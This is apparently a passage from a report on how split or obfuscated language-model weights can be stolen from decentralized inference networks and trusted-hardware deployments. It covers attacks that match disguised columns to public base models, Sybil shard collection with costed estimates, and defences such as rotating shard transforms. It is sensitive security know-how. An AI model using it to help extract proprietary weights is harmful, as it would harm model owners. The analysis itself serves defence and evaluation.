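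These estimates could change a lot if the secret model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, because the attacker can then fill any gap with the public layers instead of random ones. They could also change a lot if the network keeps transforming its shards so that pieces from different days don't fit together, because the recordings may then stop fitting as well. An attacker who has nearly all the layers may not need to train anything. In a network where servers choose their own layers, as in Petals, an attacker who lacks stage 4 can start another machine and offer to serve it.

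## What does an attacker gain when the secret model was built from a public one?

The attacker gains a good substitute for every part of the model they don't have. Many proprietary models are fine-tuned, meaning the owner took an open-weight model and trained it further on private data. This usually changes the weights only slightly, so an attacker who lacks some layers can use the public model's layers instead and then has to learn only the difference. Several published schemes for hiding a fine-tuned model on somebody else's machine have failed for the same reason.

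### A small difference to learn

Each secret weight matrix W is the public matrix P plus a change Δ:

W = P + Δ

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, measured how little fine-tuning changes a model's matrices. They treated each column as an arrow and compared its direction before and after. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. The distance between a fine-tuned column and its public original averaged 0.0006, while the next closest public column was 0.80 away. Anyone who sees a fine-tuned column can therefore tell which public column it came from.

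The change also tends to have a low rank. Wang and colleagues cite work in which its rank was as low as 0.5 percent of the original matrix's. For the 8,192 × 8,192 query matrix in Llama 3 70B, that would be a rank of 41, so Δ would be the product of an 8,192 × 41 matrix and a 41 × 8,192 matrix. An attacker without that layer would have to find about 670,000 numbers instead of 67 million.

The layers an attacker starts with probably matter as much as how many there are. Public layers come from a working model, so they do far less damage than the random layers that made the attacks on Llama 2 fail.

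### Hiding part of a model in trusted hardware

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *No Privacy Left Outside*, were the first to test systematically how a public model affects the protection gained by hiding only part of a secret one. They studied models on phones and PCs, where the attacker owns the device. Trusted hardware can keep a model secret, but running a whole model inside it is up to 50 times slower. Designers therefore put part of the model inside and leave the rest on an ordinary graphics card, where the attacker can read it. This resembles a network in which the attacker runs nearly every machine.

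The attacker took a public model with the same architecture as the secret one, copied in the exposed weights, and trained the result on the secret model's answers. The attacker used fewer than 1 percent as many queries as there were training examples. A second attacker had the same public model and answers but no exposed weights. The table shows the accuracy of the first attacker's copy divided by that of the second's, averaged over three image-recognition models and four datasets.

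| Scheme | What the trusted hardware hides | Accuracy relative to the comparison attacker |
|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | The last layer | 3.92× |
| Serdab | The first four layers | 4.03× |
| Magnitude | The largest 1% of the weights, and the activation functions | 3.91× |
| SOTER | A random 20% of the layers (the rest are rescaled) | 3.76× |
| ShadowNet | The activation functions (the other layers are disguised) | 4.28× |
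| No protection | Nothing | 4.28× |

Every scheme left the attacker nearly as well off as no protection at all. The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent, but this conclusion holds whichever are used. The introduction gives 3.76 to 3.92 for the schemes and 4.24 for no protection, while the individual ShadowNet results average about 3.98.

With ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, the attacker's copy was 81.6 percent accurate when no layers were hidden, 78.0 percent when the first four were hidden, and 15.4 percent when all of them were. Attackers who had only random replacements for the first layers did far worse on Llama 2, although the two models are too different to compare directly. Hiding the first layers seems to protect a fine-tuned model much less than one with no public base.

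To hide enough of the model that the exposed part stopped helping the attacker, the trusted hardware had to do 82 to 95 percent of the computation on average, depending on the scheme. The amount needed was also hard to predict. When Zhang and colleagues hid the last layers of the AlexNet model, 39 percent of the computation was enough for two of the datasets, but the other two needed 100 percent.

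The exposed weights also leaked information about the private training data. In a membership test, an attacker guesses whether a particular record was in the training set. Against ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, attackers were right 68 to 84 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. For a firm that fine-tuned its model on patient records, this leak might matter more than the theft of the model.

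### Keeping the private weights separate from the start

Zhang and colleagues blame the order of the steps. Owners train the model first and divide it afterwards, by which time the private data has altered every layer. Their remedy, TEESlice, divides first:

1. The owner takes a public model and freezes its weights.
2. The owner adds small private parts, called slices, that connect nearby layers. Each is 18 times smaller than the layer it connects to.
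3. The owner trains only the slices on the private data.
4. The owner removes the least important slices, retrains the others, and repeats this for as long as accuracy stays close to that of an ordinary fine-tuned model.

The graphics card then holds only public weights, and the trusted hardware runs the slices and activation functions. Thieves' copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as the comparison attacker's, although the trusted hardware did only about 5 percent of the computation. Most models lost little or no accuracy, but ResNet18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9 to 76.8 percent. In a test on one language model, BART, theft also fell to the level of the comparison attacker.

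For large language models, Zhang and colleagues suggest combining TEESlice with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that keeps the public weights fixed and trains a low-rank addition to them. The private part can then be up to 10,000 times smaller than the model.

In a network, the operators would hold the public layers and the owner would keep the private additions. But the owner's machine would have to run its additions at every layer, which would make the network about as slow as matrix splitting over the internet. The operators would also see what enters and leaves each addition, and could train an imitation of it.

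TEESlice prevents such imitation with random masks. The trusted processor adds random numbers r to the hidden state h, the card multiplies the sum by the public matrix P, and the processor subtracts rP:

(h + r)P − rP = hP

Each r is safe to use only once, and computing rP takes as much arithmetic as computing hP. Zhang and colleagues compute rP in an offline phase, so they don't count it as part of the work of running the model. That may suit a phone that sits idle at night, but an owner who uses a network because they lack computing power would still have to do just as much arithmetic in advance.

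### Reordering and rescaling the columns

Another approach leaves the secret weights on the graphics card but disguises them. The card multiplies by the disguised matrix, and the trusted processor corrects the result. The correction has to take little computation, or there would be no point in using the card.

Suppose the public matrix has two rows and three columns. The owner fine-tunes it, multiplies the columns by 10, 0.5 and 2, and moves the last column to the front. The number in brackets is the column's lower entry divided by its upper entry, which gives the column's direction.

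| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 4, 3 (0.75) | 1, 5 (5.0) | −3, 1 (−0.33) |
| Secret | 4.1, 3.0 (0.73) | 1.0, 5.2 (5.2) | −3.0, 1.1 (−0.37) |
| Exposed | −6.0, 2.2 (−0.37) | 41, 30 (0.73) | 0.5, 2.6 (5.2) |

For the input (1, 2), the card returns −1.6, 101 and 5.7. The trusted processor divides these by 2, 10 and 0.5 and restores the order, which gives the correct answer of 10.1, 11.4 and −0.8.

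But neither step changes a column's direction. The second exposed column has a ratio of 0.73, and only the first public column has a similar ratio, 0.75. The exposed column is also about ten times as long as the public one, which reveals the multiplier. Matching is even easier in a real model, because its columns contain hundreds or thousands of numbers and unrelated columns are almost at right angles.

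Wang and colleagues built an attack called ArrowMatch on this principle, adding a short round of training to correct the lengths. Against five published schemes, it matched more than 98 percent of the columns. Its copies were 1.67 times as accurate as a comparison attacker's. With no disguise, the ratio was 1.70.

### A mask with one direction

Wang and colleagues also proposed a stronger disguise, ArrowCloak. Before reordering the columns, it replaces each column wᵢ with pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv, where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers and v is a secret column that is the same for every i. This changes every column's direction, and the trusted processor needs only one extra product, the input times v, to correct the result. Wang and colleagues argued that removing the disguise amounts to solving "learning with errors", a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography.

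In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) broke ArrowCloak using only the exposed weights and the public model. The mask changes each column along the same single direction, and it is so strong that this direction is easy to find in the exposed matrix. The attacker ignores that direction. In a column of 768 numbers, the remaining 767 directions are enough to match the column to its counterpart in the public model. In six tests, the attack matched at least 99.92 percent of the columns. Rebuilt versions of BERT, GPT-2 and an image model gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5 percent of inputs. The attack on BERT took less than 12 seconds.

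The cryptographic argument for ArrowCloak was also backwards. Showing that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as learning with errors requires proving that anyone who could break it could also solve learning with errors. Rewriting ArrowCloak as a learning-with-errors problem doesn't prove that.

Using more secret directions makes the model harder to rebuild, but the extra computation cancels the savings. With 512 directions, the rebuilt BERT agreed with the original only 48 percent of the time on a task with two possible answers, but correcting the results took about as much arithmetic as doing the protected multiplications inside the trusted hardware. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same dilemma across the field, where schemes with security guarantees are slow and efficient ones are insecure.

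### Collapse

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show how widely the weakness is shared. They analysed seven published schemes and found only four operations: reordering the columns (Π), rescaling them (D), adding a sparse mask that alters a few entries (S), and adding a low-rank mask (L), which generalises ArrowCloak's single direction to a few. However a designer combines these, the exposed matrix has the form

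(W + S + L) D Π

Each operation leaves most of the column directions intact. Reordering and rescaling don't change them, a sparse mask changes only a few numbers in each column, and a low-rank mask affects only a few dimensions. The team's attack, Collapse, compares several disguised versions of the same matrix to remove the low-rank mask. It then matches the columns with the public model, replaces suspicious entries with public ones, and trains briefly on labelled examples, using at most 1 percent of the original training set.

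Zhou and colleagues tested Collapse on BERT, the image model ViT, and two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The table gives the copies' average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

| Scheme | Operations | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Rescaling | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reordering | 90.6% |
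| ArrowCloak | Reordering, rescaling, low-rank mask | 90.3% |
| Combined scheme | All four | 90.0% |
| No disguise | None | 91.1% |
| Weights fully hidden | Attacker has only the public model | 62.5% |

All the disguises together reduced the attacker's accuracy by only about one percentage point. *LoRO* (Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had reported a stealing accuracy of only 0.94 times the baseline for its scheme, but Collapse raised it to 1.45 times. This may be partly because the disguises do stop an attacker who trains directly on the disguised weights. When Zhou and colleagues did this, their copies averaged about 40 percent accuracy, worse than starting from the public model alone.

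Collapse compares disguised versions of the same matrix, which the defence itself produces. Owners regularly refresh the secret order, multipliers and masks to make old observations useless, but the underlying weights don't change. Each refresh therefore gives the attacker another view of the matrix, so refreshing more often can make the theft easier.

The tests covered only small models and classification tasks, each accuracy figure comes from a single run, and the team tested the weight transformations rather than the complete systems. Still, the result was consistent across so many schemes that it is hard to attribute to chance.

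Zhou and colleagues also propose a stronger scheme, which mixes the columns in pairs and the rows in pairs. Collapse's copies averaged 62 percent against it, no better than copies made without any exposed weights, and its overhead was about the same as ArrowCloak's. But on one task, the copy of the smaller Qwen model was still 1.31 times as accurate as the comparison attacker's. The team tested the scheme only against the existing attack, which looks for unmixed columns, and explicitly does not claim general security. Each exposed number still blends only about four of the original weights, so an attack designed for this scheme may well succeed. ArrowCloak also looked safe when its designers tested it against an attack made for earlier schemes.

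### Networks that serve fine-tuned models

A network that splits a model by layer gives each operator the unobfuscated weights of its layers. Suppose a firm fine-tunes Llama 3 70B and splits it evenly across ten operators. Any operator can subtract the public weights from its shard and see exactly what the firm changed in that tenth of the model. An attacker who has every shard except the fourth can fill the gap with layers 25 to 32 of Meta's public model and have a working model without training a replacement on recorded traffic.

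It is unclear how much of the firm's improvement an attacker would get from five stages, or from two. In the image experiments, the exposed part kept helping the attacker until it was only 5 to 18 percent of the computation, so even one or two stages out of ten might be worth stealing.

The safest course is to put nothing secret in the network. The firm could leave the first 72 layers as Meta published them, train only the last eight, and run those eight and the output matrix on its own machine, which would need about 16 gigabytes for the weights. This adds no round trips, unlike a private addition in every layer.

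The design would probably reduce the model's quality. Zhang and colleagues tested eNNclave, a similar design in which only the last layer is private, and found that accuracy fell by 34 percent on average. Eight private layers can hold more private knowledge than one, but how much accuracy a large language model would lose is an open question. The design also does not protect users' prompts, because all the operators' layers are public.

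### Models trained from scratch

The attacker loses most of this advantage if no related model is public. The attacker then has no public layers to put in a gap, so must train replacements from random weights, and has no public columns to match with the disguised ones. Wang and colleagues assume a public base because, they argue, training from scratch is prohibitively expensive. That is true of most firms but not of the leading laboratories, so the success rates above are weak evidence about attacks on those laboratories' models.

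Without the public model, an attacker could still strip a low-rank mask by using the steps of Collapse that compare disguised versions with one another. The columns would then be in an unknown order with unknown multipliers, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could build a working model from them. An attacker in an ordinary layer-split network doesn't face this problem, because the operators' weights are already readable and in order.

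A base model also doesn't have to be public to help an attacker who has a copy. If a laboratory continues training a model whose earlier version has leaked, the attacker can use the old layers in place of missing new ones. How well they fit would depend on the amount of training between the two versions. The distance of 0.0006 comes from light fine-tuning, with at most ten passes through the data. Months of further training would presumably move the columns much further.

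## How long would it take one attacker with many identities to collect every shard?

If a network assigns stages at random, an attacker with 1 percent of the machines has a 50 percent chance of having held every stage of a 20-stage model after about 67 reassignments. That takes less than ten weeks if the network reassigns machines daily, and less than three days if hourly. The attacker breaks no visible rule, since they run each stage correctly, copy it, leave, and rejoin under another name.

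### Why a network can't tell its operators apart

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered computers that know one another only through messages. He showed that without a central authority to vouch for participants, one party can always pose as several, except under unrealistic assumptions about everyone's resources.

The only direct way to test whether identities are separate is to set them tasks that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving several puzzles at once or storing a lot of data. But a party with ten times the resources of the weakest machine the network accepts can still pass as ten participants. The test also has to reach everyone at the same moment, or one machine can pass it under one name, free its resources and pass again under another, any number of times.

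Requiring existing members to vouch for newcomers doesn't stop one attacker from adding many identities. If each newcomer needs five members to vouch for it, an attacker who gets five identities accepted can use them to vouch for any number of invented ones.

According to Douceur, resource tests would work only if all participants had nearly identical resources and the whole system checked every identity at the same time. He considered neither condition realistic in a large network. A mix of home computers and data-centre cards doesn't meet the first.

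The second weakness is the most useful to someone stealing weights. An attacker trying to win votes needs many identities at once, but a thief can use them one after another, because each copied shard stays on the thief's disk after the identity is gone. Long and colleagues call this a piecewise Sybil attack.

### The odds of a complete set

Take a network with S stages and R replicas of each. An attacker owns a fraction p of the machines, and in every period the network draws a machine at random for each of the R × S places. The chance of success after T periods follows in four steps:

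1. Any given place goes to somebody else with probability 1 − p.
2. Each stage has R places in each of T periods, so the attacker misses it every time with probability (1 − p)^(RT).
3. The attacker has therefore held that stage at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^(RT).
4. For all S stages, the probability is [1 − (1 − p)^(RT)]^S.

Long and colleagues derive the same formula. It treats the draws as independent, which is nearly true when the network has many more machines than places. They also give a shorter approximation, (pRT)^S. The table compares the two for p = 0.01, R = 5 and S = 20.

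| Periods | Stages held so far, on average | Chance of having held all 20 | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6 in 10²⁷ | 1 in 10²⁶ |
| 10 | 7.9 | 9 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 20 | 12.7 | 0.01% | 100% |
| 50 | 18.4 | 18% | 9 billion percent |
| 67 | 19.3 | 50% | Meaningless |
| 100 | 19.9 | 88% | Meaningless |

The approximation is useless once pRT gets close to 1. Long and colleagues use it to estimate that an attack succeeds after roughly 1/(pR) periods, which is 20 in this example. The exact chance of success by then is about 1 in 9,000. The attack takes more than three times as long, which still gives the model's owner little protection.

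The attacker spends most of the time waiting for the last few stages. An attacker who needs any 19 of the 20 stages has an even chance of collecting them within about 50 periods.

The result depends heavily on the attacker's share. Long and colleagues expect p to lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, with 3 to 100 replicas and about 10 to 100 stages. Within those ranges, the attacker can reach an even chance of collecting every shard after as few as 3 periods or as many as about 166,000, which would be 19 years at one period per hour. A very large network therefore protects its weights from an attacker whose share stays very small.

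A period can't be shorter than the time it takes to download a shard. One-twentieth of Llama 3 70B is 6.8 gigabytes, which takes about nine minutes to download on a home connection at 100 megabits per second. If the network allowed immediate reassignment, 67 periods would take about ten hours.

### More stages and more replicas

For a small p, the number of periods needed for an even chance is approximately

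T ≈ (ln S + 0.37) / (pR)

Splitting the model more finely helps little, because the number of stages appears only inside a logarithm. With 80 stages instead of 20, the attacker has an even chance of having collected every shard after about 95 periods instead of 67, or about 40 percent more time. The network has four times as many places to fill, so an attacker with 1 percent of the machines gets four places per period instead of one. But at 50 milliseconds per trip, the waiting time per token rises from about 1 second to about 4.

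Replicas keep the model running when volunteers switch off their machines, but each extra copy of a stage gives the attacker another chance to receive it. With ten replicas of each stage instead of five, the attacker would need 34 periods rather than 67 to collect every shard. With a single replica, the attacker would need about 336 periods, but any one operator could stop the whole model by going offline.

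This comparison assumes that the pool of machines stays the same, so adding replicas brings more of the attacker's waiting machines into service. If honest newcomers supply the extra machines instead, the attacker's share falls, which roughly offsets the effect of adding replicas.

### Who decides which stage a machine gets

Random assignment is a fairly good rule for the owner, provided that nobody manipulates it. *VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for checking the results of decentralized inference, lists among its threats a dishonest scheduler that biases the assignment of roles. Such a scheduler could give an accomplice each missing stage in turn.

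*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib et al., 2025) describes a network for training models in which a central orchestrator assigns layers to machines. Anyone may register at any time. At the next full synchronisation, the newcomer copies the current weights for its assigned layer from machines that already serve that layer. Someone who registered repeatedly could collect different layers.

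IOTA's validators, who check the work of others, could collect shards without re-registering. A validator picks a machine at random, copies its weights and repeats part of its computation to see whether the results match. Each check for cheating therefore gives the validator a copy of one shard's weights. If a model had 20 equally common shards, a validator would have a 50% chance of having copied them all after about 67 checks.

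Letting operators choose their own stages is the worst rule for secrecy. An attacker with one machine can collect 20 stages in 20 periods, and an attacker with 20 machines can collect them in one. Petals comes close to this rule because each server picks its own layers, and an operator could modify the software to pick different ones.

An attacker could also manipulate assignment by load. In *SWARM Parallelism* (2023), another method for training on unreliable machines, the machine with the shortest queue in the least busy stage periodically moves to the busiest stage. An attacker who lacks one stage could knock some of that stage's machines offline, which would overload the rest and make the stage the likely destination for the next machine to move.

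Some networks favour fast machines. Angione and colleagues say that Nesa considers hardware capacity, throughput and bandwidth when choosing nodes. If this made the attacker's machines twice as likely to be chosen as the average machine, the 67 periods would fall to about 34.

If the network assigned places to operators in proportion to their stake (the tokens they deposit), p would be the attacker's share of the stake. A party with 10 percent would have an even chance after six or seven periods. This rule protects the weights only if no one holds a large share of the stake, but one party often does.

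### What the attack would cost

Suppose the network fills its 100 places each day by drawing from a pool of 500 machines. An attacker with 1 percent of the pool runs five machines for 67 days, or 8,040 hours of card time. At $2 per hour, an illustrative price for a data-centre card, that costs about $16,000. An attacker with 50 machines would pay roughly the same but need only about a week, because ten times the machines finish in about a tenth of the time.

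The true cost could well be lower. A 6.8-gigabyte shard fits on a much cheaper card, and if the network pays its operators, those payments would offset part of the attacker's costs.

Long and colleagues measure a model's protection by its excludability ratio, the computation needed to obtain an equivalent model by attack divided by the computation needed to train it from scratch. Training a model of 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, or over 4 million hours on a card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second. The ratio for this attack is therefore about 0.002. Even at ten times the rental price, stealing the model would be far cheaper than training it.

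#### Deposits and reputation

Requiring a deposit adds little to the attacker's cost. If each of the five machines required $10,000, the attacker would have $50,000 tied up for 67 days. At 5 percent annual interest, that would cost about $460, plus the risk that the token loses value. The network can confiscate deposits only for misbehaviour it can detect, and it cannot detect an operator copying a shard.

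Reputation systems have the same weakness. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) tested them in federated learning, where participants train a shared model on their own data and vote on whether to accept each new version. When 300 false identities made up 30 percent of the network, votes weighted by reputation gave the right verdict 84.2 percent of the time. The figure was 62.8 percent when every newcomer had to solve a puzzle and 47.6 percent when votes were weighted by stake. Reputation did well because the false identities had no record of useful work, but an attacker stealing weights does useful work and so earns a good reputation.

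*Fortytwo* (2025) describes a network whose nodes rank one another's answers. The network looks for pairs of nodes that rank each other suspiciously highly, and nodes whose reputation falls too low have to pass the entry test again. This may catch people who submit low-effort answers and vote for themselves, but an attacker collecting shards has no reason to do either.

#### Hardware proofs and fixed assignments

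Long and colleagues require participants to prove that they have at least one real machine. This excludes participants with no hardware, but not the attacker in the priced example, who is already renting real cards.

A secret key built into each card would be a stronger check, because the network could recognise a returning card and give it the same stage. The attacker would then need a different card for each new assignment, but rental companies supply cards by the hour. Douceur points out that such a scheme also implicitly relies on the manufacturer as a central authority.

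Long fixed assignments are more promising. Long and colleagues suggest keeping each machine on its stage, making newcomers wait, and preferring those that have waited longest. A thief who leaves and rejoins is then likely to get their old place back if few other machines are waiting, or to lose out to others if many are. This would seriously slow down someone with one or two machines. (The team's main defence is different, and involves repeatedly changing the weights so that stages copied at different times don't fit together.)

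With fixed assignments, the thief's expense depends mainly on the number of new identities, each assigned one random stage. For 20 stages, a 50 percent chance of collecting them all takes about 67 identities. If the network returned deposits only after 30 days of service, renting 67 cards for that long would cost about $96,000 at the same $2 per hour. That is six times as much as before but still about 1 percent of the computing cost of training.

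Finer splitting helps more here, because an attacker would need about 380 identities to collect all 80 stages. If an identity costs no less for a smaller shard, the attack becomes more than five times as expensive. An owner who wants to rely on small shards should therefore charge for identities as well as hardware.

#### Identity checks

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack. The authority has to make sure nobody gets two certificates, which in practice means manual or in-person checks. It also has to find and cancel stolen certificates.

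Checking who joins is realistic for a closed group. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026) proposes a registry that rejects unauthorised participants, so the system ignores their updates. Volunteers have accepted such checks too. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) mentions an earlier volunteer training run that admitted people through an approved list.

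A network that checks identities is no longer permissionless, and its owner has to trust whoever does the checking. A thief could still pay 67 people to register with genuine documents, but any of them could expose the scheme, and that risk is a much bigger deterrent than a $16,000 rental bill.

### What has happened on live networks

There is good evidence that people create false identities on AI networks for money, and that control of some networks is highly concentrated. The cases below don't involve the theft of secret weights, which public networks rarely host.

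The largest reported case is io.net, the marketplace for whole graphics cards. In April 2024, its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, said that about 1.8 million fake cards had tried to connect in a single spike, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. The motive was apparently to collect rewards. The network had recently reported over half a million nodes, of which the company's tests initially verified 120,000, according to Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop*.

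The company admitted that it had counted fake hardware, so the basic event is credible. The 1.8 million figure comes from Shadid, who gave it while critics were accusing io.net of exaggerating its size. Fake cards also can't run a stage of a model, so the episode shows how readily people invent identities but not how many real machines they would bring.

In February 2026, Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the operators of Kimwolf, a network of hacked devices, said they had accidentally disrupted the anonymity network I2P by trying to add 700,000 of the devices as nodes. I2P users noticed the outages on the same day. Few hacked devices could run part of a large language model, but a rule such as one identity per internet address would do little against an attacker who controls that many.

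The best data on concentration come from Bittensor, a blockchain network of separate markets, called subnets, in which miners do AI work and validators score it. Validators' influence depends on their stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets from 20 March 2023 to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets were enough for a 51 percent majority.

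Those figures somewhat overstate the problem, because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who don't need a large stake for their role. Among validators alone, the richest 1 percent still held 66 percent of the stake in the median subnet. Wallets also don't correspond exactly to people, since one person can own several and a validator's stake can include tokens delegated by others. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company. Their data end just before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor values its subnets, so the current figures may differ.

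They propose capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, which in their calculations increases the number of wallets needed for a majority. But a large holder could stay under the cap by dividing the same tokens among many wallets. The cap only works if the network can tell whether wallets have different owners, which is the problem Douceur described.

A more recent dispute about control of Bittensor remains unresolved. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI, a major subnet developer, announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Bittensor co-founder Jacob Steeves had suspended payments to Covenant's subnets and kept effective control of the network. Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend payments and had no more privileges than other token holders. According to The Block's *Bittensor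 co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), Steeves did not respond to the claim that he controls the three-person group that approves network upgrades.

These allegations are unproven. But in a network that hosted secret weights, anyone who controlled upgrades could change the assignment software to send every stage to their own machines, without needing false identities.

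## Can shards be changed so that pieces taken at different times do not fit together?

Yes, but a thief may be able to make them fit again with little computation. Pluralis Research, a company that trains models over the internet, has designed a method called Unextractable Protocol Models. It keeps changing every shard without changing the model's answers, so a shard copied on Monday doesn't work with a neighbouring shard copied on Friday. Long and colleagues, who designed the method, found that repairing a mismatched model by retraining took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train one from scratch. But a thief might be able to avoid retraining by copying the same shard on both days, or by sending the same prompts on both days, because comparing the results could reveal how to convert one day's version to the other's. The team did not test either shortcut.

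### Paying contributors from a model that nobody can take

Pluralis wants strangers to train large models together and share the income from them. As Long points out, a thief with all the weights could run the finished model in an ordinary data centre at a lower cost than the network, which would then lose its customers. Contributors who foresaw this would have no reason to join. Pluralis' *A Third Path* sums up the puzzle as "how can a model be open, but also monetizable?" The company's answer is to publish the code and training data but let nobody hold the full weights, not even the people who trained them. (The team acknowledges that such a model would also be hard to inspect or switch off.)

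In Long's plan, contributors earn credentials in proportion to the computation they supply. Using the model requires a credential, and contributors can sell access to others.

The company has a commercial interest in the method's success. Alexander Long, the paper's first author, is the company's founder and chief executive (Weiss, 2025, *Pluralis raises $7.6 million from prominent investors to take on OpenAI*).

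### How much protection is enough?

Long and colleagues write the excludability ratio, which the previous section used to price a theft, as follows:

E = C(M′) / C(M)

C(M) is the computation used to train the original model, M, and C(M′) is the computation a thief uses to obtain a copy, M′, including the computation for running machines in the network. The copy has to perform as well as the original within an agreed margin, such as 0.5 points of perplexity. The ratio C(M′)/C(M) is 0 if all the weights leak, and 1 if the thief gains nothing from the network and trains a model from the published code and data. For ordinary shard collection, the ratio was about 0.002.

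Long and colleagues think a model is very likely out of an attacker's reach if the ratio of the computation needed to steal it to the computation needed to train it is above 0.1. In 2024, Long had asked for a ratio above 1, so that stealing the model would take more computation than training it. Pluralis' *Protocol Learning, Protocol Models and the Great Convergence* describes its models as meeting that stricter standard. The ratio measured in the retraining test was 0.6, which meets the 0.1 standard but not the stricter one.

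The ratio also doesn't measure the absolute cost. Training a model of 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 100 hours on one data-centre card, or $200 at $2 per hour, so even a ratio of 1 would not protect a model that small.

### One change, worked through

Suppose stage 3 ends by multiplying its hidden state by a matrix V, and stage 4 begins by multiplying what it receives by a matrix U. One change runs as follows:

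1. Stage 3's operator generates a random invertible matrix T and its inverse T⁻¹, and sends both to stage 4's operator.
2. Stage 3's operator replaces V with VT.
3. Stage 4's operator replaces U with T⁻¹U.
4. Both delete T and T⁻¹.

The model still gives the same answers, because VT × T⁻¹U = VU. The table shows an example with 2-by-2 matrices.

| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| V, old end of stage 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |
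| U, old start of stage 4 | 3, 0 | 1, 2 |
| T | 0.6, 0.8 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| T⁻¹ | 0.6, −0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| VT, new end of stage 3 | −1, 2 | −0.8, 0.6 |
| T⁻¹U, new start of stage 4 | 1, −1.6 | 3, 1.2 |

For the input (1, 1), the old stage 3 sends (1, 3), and the old stage 4 turns it into (6, 6). The new stage 3 sends (−1.8, 2.6), which the new stage 4 also turns into (6, 6). But if a thief joins the old stage 3 to the new stage 4, the result is (10, 2).

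Each later change applies another random matrix on top of the earlier ones. To join a copy of stage 3 to a later copy of stage 4, a thief needs the product of all the transforms in between, called the bridge matrix. Nobody can check that operators delete their transforms, so the design assumes that a thief keeps every one they see. A thief who was present for only one change could still join copies from just before and just after it, so new machines must wait for two changes before they start work.

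The team mostly uses orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a hidden state without changing its length. It picks them at random, with every orthogonal matrix equally likely, so that a thief has no pattern to exploit. T in the example is one such rotation.

### Normalisation and skip connections

Two features of transformers complicate the change. The first is normalisation, which divides each hidden state by a measure of its length before the next weight matrix uses it. A transform that isn't orthogonal alters the length and would spoil the result. Long and colleagues therefore add a matrix Q to the normalisation step. It undoes all past transforms before the length is measured, but it also applies a random rotation chosen at the start, so an operator can't use a single copy of Q to work out the transforms. (Normalisation also multiplies each number by its own learned factor. The team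 moves these factors into the next weight matrix.)

The other complication is the skip connection. A layer adds its result to its input, so part of the hidden state normally passes through unchanged. After a change, however, the hidden state arrives with one transform applied and has to leave with another. The team therefore multiplies the skipped part by T₁⁻¹T₂, where T₁ is the transform at the start of the stage and T₂ is the one at its end. The team's strongest security claim depends on this matrix, which links the two transforms.

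### What frequent changes cost

Long and colleagues measured the overhead of changing the shards every 30 seconds on Llama 3.2 1B, processing four texts of 1,024 tokens at a time. Latency rose by 3 percent, traffic by 0.1 percent and graphics memory by 10 percent, mostly to store four extra square matrices in each layer. One change takes about 0.05 seconds on a data-centre card, nearly all of it spent generating the random matrix. That is only 0.17 percent of 30 seconds, but the 3 percent latency figure makes sense if each of the model's 16 layers takes its own 0.05 seconds.

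A bigger model would need more time and bandwidth. In Llama 3 70B, a transform has 8,192 × 8,192 numbers, and generating one would take about 64 times as long, or 3 seconds. At four bytes per number, it takes up 268 megabytes, so a home connection at 100 megabits per second would spend 21 of every 30 seconds sending it. These demands look manageable, because operators could generate the matrices in advance, send a short random seed instead of the matrix, or make changes less often.

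Repeated changes also add rounding errors. After 10,000 changes at 32-bit precision, the perplexity of Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B on Wikipedia text had moved by less than 0.01. At 16-bit precision, which is common for running models, the errors eventually made the models unusable. The team fixes this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights on disk, applying every change to that copy, and loading a rounded version onto the card. This made the drift negligible at every precision tested. At one change every 30 seconds, 10,000 changes cover only three and a half days. But if the copy on disk uses 64-bit numbers, the team's error formula implies a relative error of only about one in ten thousand after a year.

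The method also works during training, though not with every optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight updates). The team trained three sizes of GPT-2 on 1.9 billion tokens of web text with the Muon optimiser, changing the shards every half a million tokens. With orthogonal transforms, the final loss stayed within 0.01 of ordinary training for all three. Transforms that noticeably stretched the hidden states made training worse or unstable. The method doesn't work with AdamW, a very common optimiser, because AdamW keeps a running average of squared gradients, and squaring loses the signs that the operators would need to transform that average correctly.

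All these tests were simulations on a single machine. Long and colleagues note that real delays and traffic would depend on the network, and that they did not study leaks through timing or other side channels.

### Repairing a mismatched model by retraining

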